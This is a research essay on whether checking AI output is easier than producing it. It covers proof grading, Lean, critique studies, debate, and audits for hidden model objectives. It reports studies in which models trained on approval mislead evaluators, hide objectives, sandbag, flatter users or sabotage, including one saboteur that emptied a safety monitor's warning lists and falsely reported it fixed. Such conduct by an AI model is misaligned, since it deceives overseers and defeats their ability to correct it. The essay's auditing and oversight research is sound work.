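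One problem asks for a quantity defined for a symmetry structure called D₈. The answer is 11,504, the number of objects called left cells. A plausible wrong solution counts a different kind of object and gets 170. A related problem asks for the same quantity for another structure, E₇, and a model that copies the wrong solution will count the wrong objects again.

With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, this method scored a correct solution above an incorrect one 80% of the time, compared with 71% when the model graded solutions directly. Both methods used 64 attempts or verdicts per solution. The authors' own solutions benefited most. Mathematicians often write tersely, and direct grading scored the author's solution above the average wrong one on only 49% of problems, compared with 83% for this method. Of 112 wrong solutions that direct grading overrated, 71% skipped steps that a reader would need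 to check them.

The result reversed on contest problems, where the top-ranked solution was correct 94% of the time with direct grading by the smaller gpt-oss model and 86% with the new method. This happened because a model that can already solve the related problem gains nothing from the example. The method also needs related problems of suitable difficulty with known answers. It measures whether a solution contains a useful method, which is not quite the same as whether the solution is valid, so a proof with the right idea and one fatal gap could score very well.

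### Lean

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, avoids most of these problems. The author writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean, and a small program checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic. Nobody has to judge whether the argument is convincing, and F is zero for practical purposes.

Formal proofs are harder for models to generate than proofs in ordinary language. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave valid proofs in ordinary language for almost 83% of a set of problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, while the best formal prover they compared it with solved less than 19%. Formal provers have improved a great deal since, and many of the AI-written manuscripts of 2026 came with Lean code. But Grayzel expects people to grade most proofs in ordinary language until formal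 methods cover the breadth of research mathematics.

Lean also checks only the statement it is given. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. The formal version should state that beyond any number there is some p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. If the author writes "or" in place of "and", the statement follows easily from the fact that there are infinitely many primes, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it. Other slips are harder to see. For natural numbers, Lean computes 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula copied faithfully from a paper may mean something different in Lean.

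Searching for proofs makes errors in formal statements more dangerous. Suppose 5% of formal statements don't match their authors' intent, and these are easy enough that a prover succeeds on 90% of them. If it succeeds on 2% of the faithful statements, which are hard, then about 70% of the theorems it proves are misstated. With Lean, people don't have to check the long proof, but someone still has to check that the short statement and its definitions express what was intended.

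## Human checkers, with and without AI help

The experts who graded proofs in those studies worked carefully, but each probably still got about 5% of the verdicts wrong. Most people who judge a model's answers have less time and know less about the subject. Filtering by a person, like filtering by a model, helps when the true acceptance rate T exceeds the false acceptance rate F.

"Easier to check" can mean that checking takes less time, needs less expertise, or leads to fewer mistakes. These don't always go together. Reading through a translation is quicker than translating, but the reader has to know both languages and may still miss a sentence that is fluent but wrong.

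### Planted flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment on whether a model can help people check summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One summary said that a story about a quiet, hard-working king was set in a medieval kingdom. A good critique pointed out that the story was set in a video game, since the king was "Minecraft Steve".

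For each question, the researchers collected one summary from a model, one that a worker wrote honestly, and one in which the same worker deliberately hid a flaw. Six other workers then looked for flaws, with no time limit. Each saw one of the three summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the model.

The author of each misleading summary then judged whether the others had found the flaw. Unaided workers found it 27% of the time, and workers with critiques 45%. The published standard errors of 5 points suggest roughly 80 to 100 misleading summaries in each condition. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

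These miss rates are high for a task that took people ten minutes at most and that Saunders and colleagues did not consider very hard. Workers with critiques missed fewer errors but took slightly longer, because they had more faults to write down.

The critiques could also have misled workers into reporting faults that weren't there. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided workers' criticisms valid, and 71% of those from workers with help. But the workers with help made more criticisms, so by these figures the number of invalid criticisms per summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

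If a person accepts a misleading summary whenever they miss its planted flaw, help from the model lowers F from 0.73 to 0.55. This improves T/F, and so the odds that an accepted summary is sound, unless the help also makes people reject more than about a quarter of the sound summaries they would have accepted. The experiment did not measure T. Workers found no fault in 46% of the model's own summaries without help and 22% with it, and the largest increase was in minor faults. A reader who rejected every criticised summary would probably discard many usable ones.

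### Noticing a flaw and explaining it

A critique helps a person only if the model can put the problem into words. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared three abilities on one scale. The first score is the average quality of a single answer. The second is the quality of the answer the model picks from two, based on its own estimate of whether each contains a flaw. For the third, the model critiques both answers, a person judges how serious and valid the critiques are, and the score is the quality of the answer with the less damaging critique.

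Both ways of choosing an answer did better than generating a single one wherever the models could do the task at all. This is a generation-verification gap, measured between answers to the same question.

Neither way of choosing worked better on every task. Silent verdicts worked better than critiques on summaries and on 3SAT, the logic puzzle described earlier. Critiques worked better on six-digit addition and reading comprehension, where a program stood in for the person. On summaries, the advantage of silent verdicts stayed roughly constant across five models of increasing ability. The larger models seem to have detected flaws that they did not explain.

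Another possible explanation is that a model might learn to recognise the style of a worker whose summaries often drew criticism, and mark an answer down without detecting a specific flaw. Critiques have a different advantage, because a model can suggest a fault it has low confidence in and let the person decide. That may be why critiques did better on addition, where a model has to name a wrong digit and the program confirms or rejects it.

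Human judgment was also the standard of quality for summaries, though workers comparing two summaries agreed with each other only about 75% of the time. The experiment can show that people prefer the summaries a model chooses to its average one, but not how often people are wrong.

Encouragingly, larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries, even though their summaries were harder to criticise. Workers found no fault in over 30% of the largest model's summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the smallest model's. Saunders and colleagues had trained these models only to imitate people, and they did not know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning. Later reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning, gain little from checking their own answers.

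### Bugs in code

In 2022, people still wrote more helpful critiques than models did. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that models wrote more helpful critiques of short programs than people did. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took about 50 minutes per review.

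Contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and recorded where they were. Other contractors then compared reviews of each program without knowing whether a person or a model had written each review. Both ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques, caught substantially more of the bugs than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to people writing shorter reviews, then to their unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs.

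If anything, the choice of bugs put the models at a disadvantage. The contractors had checked that a model critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. A person had already spotted each of those errors, so they were probably easier than average for people to see.

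The models also invented more bugs and raised more trivial objections than people did. Missed bugs raise F and invented bugs lower T, but the study gives neither rate because it did not turn reviews into verdicts.

Some contractors started their reviews from CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's alone. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than reviews by people working without help. The contractors therefore contributed mostly by recognising false alarms. This fits the argument that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find, although some invented flaws were convincing enough that the contractors kept them.

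McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer and the critique, and 24% of the time found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors re-rated answers from the flawless group without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time.

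The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so this is not quite a fourfold improvement. If the critic flagged a quarter of all the answers, it helped people find faults in 6% of the total, the same share that re-rating everything would find. It would then have saved three quarters of the reading without finding more faults. If it flagged nearly everything, people would have found almost four times as many faults.

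All the programs were short, single-file programs, so these results may not carry over to large projects. Human reviewers can also miss problems in larger projects. In OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Verified, engineers found serious faults in many problems that other engineers had already screened.

### What a correct program costs

Even when one review is quicker than writing the program, reviewing can take more time per correct program. Suppose each review takes 50 minutes, as it did for these contractors, and the reviewer has T = 0.9 and F = 0.3. The reviewer checks new programs from the model until one passes.

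| Generator accuracy | Review time per accepted program | Accepted programs that are correct | Review time per correct accepted program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 hour | 96% | 1 hour |
| 50% | 1 hour 23 minutes | 75% | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| 5% | 2 hours 32 minutes | 14% | 18.5 hours |

A programmer who could write the program correctly in two hours saves time by using the best generator. The middle generator saves nine minutes, but the programmer ends up with one wrong program for every three correct ones. Writing the program without AI is much quicker than using the worst generator.

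Suppose a model with the same T and F as the human reviewer filters the worst generator's programs first, and its mistakes are independent of the reviewer's. The share of correct programs among those the reviewer sees rises from 5% to 14%, and the review time per correct program falls from 18.5 hours to about 7. The reduction is smaller if the model and the reviewer tend to miss the same bugs.

### Training on approval

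Human error rates also change when developers train a model on human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) concluded from question answering and programming tasks that this training taught models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. The same thing happened when the learned verifier selected programs it had overrated, except that here the weakness was in people's judgment.

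Rising approval is poor evidence that a model has improved. In a made-up example, a model is right half the time, and people accept 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 55%. Training then makes its wrong answers more convincing, so people accept 50% of them. Approval rises to 65% although the model is no more accurate, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 73% to 62%.

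The researchers also trained models by rewarding only correct output, which meant a right answer on the question-answering task and a program that passed every unit test on the programming task. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, the reward did not improve the explanations, which were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often said they were unsure.

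Training a model for human approval therefore makes it harder for people to reject its wrong answers. Correctness training makes the model a better generator but can leave people unable to recognise its right answers, so those who have to rely on its explanations may benefit little.

### Setting two models against each other

Debate is meant to make persuasion useful to the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models argue over several rounds for different answers to a question about a short science-fiction story that the judge has not read. The researchers also run each debate with the sides swapped, so that a judge who favours the first speaker can't bias the result.

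Judges tended to reach the right answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive. The results of approval training seem to contradict this, but in that training nobody argued the other side. In a debate, greater skill helps both the debater who is wrong and the one who exposes the error. Judges benefit if true answers are easier to defend than false ones, which is plausible when debaters can cite a text.

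Debate mainly reduces the knowledge a judge needs. The judge's ignorance in this experiment was artificial, however, because anyone could remove it by reading the story. A layperson would need years of study to judge a dispute about algebraic geometry. For this reason, McAleese and colleagues call the setting a toy, though a valuable one for early research. The format also guarantees that the two sides defend different answers, one of which is right. If both answers were wrong, the judge would still have to pick one. Saunders and colleagues say that earlier experiments with human debaters, on physics problems and other subjects, had generally mixed results.

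### A counterexample anyone can check

Some of this year's mathematical results are close to the ideal case, where checking is quick, needs little expertise and almost never fails. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and compute a new list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be reversed locally, so points very close together have different outputs. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed.

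In July 2026, mathematicians using the AI model Claude Fable found a map of three variables for which this is false. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). The third of its three formulas is

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

This is 0 at the point (0, 0, −1/4). At (1, −3/2, 13/2) it is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is also 0. The remaining checks are similar arithmetic and one determinant, which a student who has taken calculus could compute.

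Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* why finding the map was much harder than checking it. The map's three formulas have degree seven, so the determinant could contain 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which must cancel. The formulas have only 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 in total, so a search through possible maps would be very unlikely to succeed.

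Other people confirmed the result on July 20, the day it was announced. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated that day, and checks in Lean appeared the same day. Understanding the result took more work, since the cancellations looked miraculous. Tao wrote his account to find a derivation with as few miracles as possible, building on a geometric explanation that others had worked out afterward.

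Because this check is so reliable, a generator can fail thousands of times without creating much work for people. A counterexample is especially convenient because people can check it directly. If the conjecture had been true, proving it would have required an argument covering every possible map, and readers would have had to follow the whole argument.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 was harder to check. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems, selected from the output of an internal model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that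 a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

Finding a wrong sign can require checking every line of a proof. The three withdrawals came from a single mistake, and nobody could have read 722 research papers closely in a day, so the number of withdrawals does not give an error rate for the collection.

None of the three had any Lean code. About 45% of the manuscripts did, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, explains that having Lean code doesn't mean the main result has a checked proof. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. In one of these papers, on Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, the headline Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed the code was anything more. The Xena post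 predicts that the remaining checks will succeed, but notes that nobody had yet done them for many of the papers.

An expert needs only a moment to compare the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem with the one in the paper. The post gives a version that looks right but doesn't exclude 0, which Lean counts as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Other statements are far longer. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard mathematical library.

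The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who reported carefully checking the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list, and it calls the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

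If the code defined one of the exceptional groups wrongly, the real group would normally be missing from the list, making the statement false and unprovable. The usual danger is the opposite, that a misstated theorem is easier to prove. An error that made the list too broad could still go undetected.

Checking a formal proof also requires running its code. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the author's computer ran out of memory checking it. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which completed the check. Lean's core checking program had a soundness bug this year, so there is still a very small chance that a proof that passes is wrong.

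Checking a formal proof can therefore require a lot of computing power and someone who knows both Lean and the field well enough to judge the definitions. Far fewer people have that expertise than know the calculus needed to check the Jacobian counterexample.

### Papers their authors may not understand

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because AI tools had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes worries about too many submissions, lower quality, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work. The conference received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. Its public list shows 1,665 papers.

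The programme committee has 99 members. Each would have to read about 17 papers if every paper had one reader, and about 50 if every paper had three. Outside reviewers share the work, but their time is limited too. The effort needed to produce a paper has fallen much faster than the effort needed to judge one.

The new rules shift some of this burden to the authors, who may submit at most five papers each. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Every paper also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the result, the ideas behind the proof and the main difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to prepare the talk with AI but require a person to give it.

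Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This saves time but compromises T, since a correct and important proof can be rejected because its author can't explain it. The committee has a reason to accept this, because conferences exist partly so that researchers can learn from each other. The video is also a weak test of correctness, since someone can understand the idea of a proof very well and still miss a wrong sign on page 40.

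Reviewers may also use language models, and they can do so without breaching confidentiality because submissions are made public. The committee expects the models to support reviewers' judgment, not replace it. But if a reviewer consults the same model that wrote the proof, the model may miss its own mistakes, as smaller models did when they judged their own answers about medical images. STOC asks authors and reviewers to disclose how they used AI, which would at least let the committee notice when the same model wrote a paper and helped review it.

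## What the measurements say about checking alignment

A model is aligned if it has the aims its developers intended. Checking this requires knowing what the model will do in situations nobody has tried, whereas checking a proof only requires deciding whether one argument is valid. Some researchers still expect that if answers are easier to check than to produce, alignment will be easier to confirm than to achieve.

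This inference has two versions. In one, AI systems do alignment research and people judge the results. In the other, people audit a finished model for hidden or unintended behaviour. The debate has mostly been about research, but most of the direct measurements come from audits.

### The case for delegating

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that people only need to build a model that does alignment research about as well as they do, and then evaluate its work. He expected this to save a lot of work because "evaluation is easier than generation" in many domains. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without playing well themselves, and buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. Companies also spend far less time judging an employee's work than the employee spends doing it, and Leike argued that promotions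 and dismissals would be essentially random if those judgments were worthless.

His figures come from NeurIPS. Writing a paper for the conference takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Chance alone would produce much of that agreement, because committees reject most papers. If each accepts a quarter, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Even with 77% agreement, each would reject 46% of the papers the other accepted. Reviewers can also agree to accept a paper that is wrong.

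Leike also argues, more persuasively, that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, research done entirely by people would suffer too. Someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, so every developer would have to solve it again.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, claims more broadly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that verification in research and development is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that people couldn't verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research. Christiano adds that his central hopes for alignment don't depend on verification being easier.

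People would also have models to help them check. Leike, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, describes one model writing a large program while another points to a line that may contain a bug, so that a person only has to check that line. With good enough assistants, people could obtain alignment research free of any flaw they could confirm once it was pointed out. For harder research, the criticism itself might be too difficult to judge, and the person would need another assistant to criticise it. Leike says the tricky part is knowing when to trust the assistant.

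He also gives exceptions to the principle. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell what the pills contain, and low-quality products often flood the market. A malicious AI system could similarly exploit a reviewer's ignorance. For example, it could plant a hidden flaw in a new model just by controlling the randomness in the model's training, and a reviewer unfamiliar with this trick would miss it. If code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it may be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

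### The buyer who doesn't know what to look for

John Wentworth thinks most goods are like the supplements. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects that if he researched anything in his house in depth, such as a keyboard, a refrigerator or a pair of flip-flops, he would find faults he had never noticed and would have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He expects delegated alignment work to have similar faults, because the people delegating it don't fully understand what they want or what to pay attention to.

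In the comments he gives cases where checking fails for other reasons. A customer who wants proof that a contractor's code is correct first has to state exactly what the code should do, which can take as much work as writing it. In another case, 100 workers each make one part of a product that works only if every part does. If the product fails, a worker may be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether their own part was to blame.

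Some readers objected that Wentworth was attacking the wrong claim, since Christiano and Leike say that checking is easier than producing, which is compatible with both being hard. A buyer who can't spot a refrigerator's flaws probably couldn't build a better one, and is still better off buying it. Wentworth replied that if survival depends on one property that people can't verify, such as whether a system is strategically deceiving them, being able to verify many others doesn't help.

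The two sides apply different standards. The readers need little more than a true acceptance rate T above the false acceptance rate F, while Wentworth needs F to be close to zero for the flaws that matter most. A verifier with T = 0.9 and F = 0.3 easily meets the first standard but fails the second. Nearly all the experiments in earlier sections test only the first.

### Research with tests and without

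The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The first aims to raise a single number, as much AI capabilities research does. The second is normal science, in which he includes mathematics, and people can evaluate it using experiments, predictions and proofs. The third is conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, where people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right and have been much less successful at reaching agreement. Much alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. He would then use the automated researchers to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual research.

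The measurements broadly fit this division. Selection worked well where programs could run tests, and there is little evidence that models can usefully judge their own work in matters of taste. But models check mathematics less reliably than its place in normal science suggests. On research-level problems that models could not solve, the scores they gave to correct and incorrect solutions were much closer together.

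In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike reports that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on hard tasks without clear standards, although much of its research on supervising AI had focused on these tasks. He doesn't think this has to stop the automation of research. Models could try many ideas, and people could ask them to replicate the most interesting results several times. One commenter objected that copies of the same model share errors of judgment, which affect every step from structuring the code to deciding which patterns are worth reporting. Replication would expose a lucky result but would probably repeat a flaw in the experiment's design.

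Carlsmith also distinguishes between judging a piece of research and judging the process that produced it. If people can't judge a result directly, they may still trust it because the same model did good work on problems they could check. This inference fails if the model is scheming, meaning it is working against its developers to gain power. Such a model could do honest work where people can check it and sabotage or withhold work elsewhere. So the more people rely on a model for research they can't evaluate, the more they need to know about the model itself.

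### From judging an answer to judging a model

In the experiments described so far, a verifier usually judged one answer at a time, and the researchers knew which answers were right. Alignment has no answer key and concerns everything a model might do. Checking can still be easier than producing when the claim is that a model misbehaves, because one transcript can show it, just as one counterexample can refute a conjecture, and people can often confirm the transcript quickly. But the claim that a model never misbehaves covers every possible input, and checking a claim like that can be harder than producing something that satisfies it. For example, writing a program that halts is easier than determining whether an arbitrary program halts.

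Testing can still put an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves. After 3,000 random tests with no misbehaviour, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000, if real use resembles the tests. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use, which makes test results harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening.

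The experiments also compare checking an answer with producing one, whereas the inference compares checking a model with training one. The summarisation experiment supports the inference on this point, since it suggested that a standard can be easier to learn than the behaviour that meets it. If so, developers could use a good verifier to train a model they couldn't have trained otherwise. But once they train against a check, passing it is weaker evidence of alignment, because the model may have learned to pass without being aligned. For instance, training on human approval made wrong answers more persuasive.

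Alignment might even be easier to achieve than to confirm. Leike says that Anthropic used fairly simple training data to address agentic misalignment (misbehaviour by models acting as agents), and that the measured rate of this misbehaviour has been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the improvement is as large as it looks, producing it took less effort than ruling out every remaining case would.

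Another difficulty is that the checker may be weaker than the model it checks, or closely related to it. The experiments give some reason for hope: small models became good judges of proofs with better prompts, critiques helped people find planted flaws, and a verifier can be useful without matching the generator's ability. But stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect, and models tend to favour errors like their own. Developers face both problems when they use existing models to audit new ones from the same family. Leike describes current alignment work as "easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. When they no longer can, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

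Finally, the errors that matter may be rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 test conversations. An audit of 2,100 conversations has an 88% chance of including at least one case, and will include about two on average. If a judge flags every dangerous conversation and 1% of the harmless ones, a person has to read about 23 transcripts to find the dangerous ones. But if the behaviour appears once in 100,000 conversations, there is a 98% chance that the audit will include no cases for even a perfect judge to flag.

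### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers can measure how well audits work by training a model to have a hidden aim and asking other people to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), with a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this aim. Three of four teams found the aim. The successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. In another exercise that year, auditors who could only query models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

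Later in 2025, Bricken, Wang and colleagues had AI agents play the game from Marks and colleagues (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*). The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. A single agent found the hidden aim 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%.

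If the runs were independent, four would be enough to include the right answer 43% of the time. There were many more than four, so either the agents tended to miss the aim together or the system often failed to recognise the right finding among the wrong ones. The 42% may also be too high, because Bricken and colleagues had used the same game to develop the agents.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviours. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The models learned the behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and were then trained by one of two methods not to confess to it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each one and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any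 guess was right.

| Access the investigator had | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus choosing how the model's replies begin | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

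For the last three rows, another model supplied a varied set of prompts. Without that help, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator used them badly or not at all. Honesty steering made the results worse, because the models often reported faults they didn't have and the investigator followed up false leads.

The best tools could reveal behaviour that depended on who the user was. One set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat. But when the models generated the user's messages, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator a lead to test. With this method, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one of these models and 14 of 16 on another.

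How the models had learned their behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Average success across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Interpretability tools helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. Marks and colleagues also trained their model on documents, which may be one reason these tools were so useful in the earlier game.

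Sheshadri and colleagues observed that it was easy to check whether evidence supported a hypothesis but hard to think of the right hypothesis. For example, one model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator had summaries that described this directly, but misread it as excessive agreement with the user. The audit therefore has a generation-verification gap, but the gap doesn't make the audit easy, because the auditor has to generate the hypotheses.

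Even at the best success rate, an audit that finds nothing leaves considerable doubt. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and audits never raise false alarms. If an audit with a 58% success rate finds nothing, the chance falls to 4.5%. With a 22% success rate, it falls only to 8%. Real audits do raise false alarms, but AuditBench can't measure how often, because all its models had a hidden behaviour. The success rates are also generous because they allow ten guesses, and a real auditor wouldn't know which one was right. But a stronger investigator with more time would probably do better.

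*AuditBench* also shows that planting a behaviour is easier than finding it. One pass through the training data was enough to make every model show its behaviour more strongly than the original model did. But this comparison doesn't measure how hard it is to train a model without flaws.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) mixed three versions of Claude that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic with two that they hadn't. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with the models, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, which coin tosses would do about 3% of the time. In one transcript, a saboteur that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor emptied the lists of warning signs that the monitor searched for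 and reported that the problem was fixed.

The agent's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the overall reports and average scores obscured it because all five models also misbehaved in less serious ways. The person found the sabotage by reading the most suspicious transcripts. This result is encouraging for detecting rare behaviour, since two of the saboteurs blatantly sabotaged fewer than 1% of ordinary coding tasks. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and one of them wrote about its "hidden goal" while reasoning.

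### The strongest replies

Those who favour delegation can point out that failures to find a flaw are mostly failures of search, which more computation can improve. Many AI auditors can look for evidence while people check only what the auditors find. Developers also have advantages a shopper lacks, such as access to a model's weights and training data and the ability to retrain it. Leike adds that developers can improve their safeguards as models gradually become more capable. One of Wentworth's critics argues that if people fail to align a model slightly more capable than themselves, research without AI is unlikely to save them, so they lose little by delegating.

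Wentworth can reply that more search helps only if the auditors would recognise the flaw when they saw it. Gradual progress has the same weakness, because a flaw that people overlook in one model can affect the research they use to build and check the next. He gives delegation a significant chance of success but doesn't expect it to work in most cases. The auditing exercises can't settle this disagreement, because they test only for flaws that someone thought to plant. In *AuditBench*, a classifier compared the investigator's guesses with a description of the hidden behaviour, and nobody has such a description for an ordinary model.
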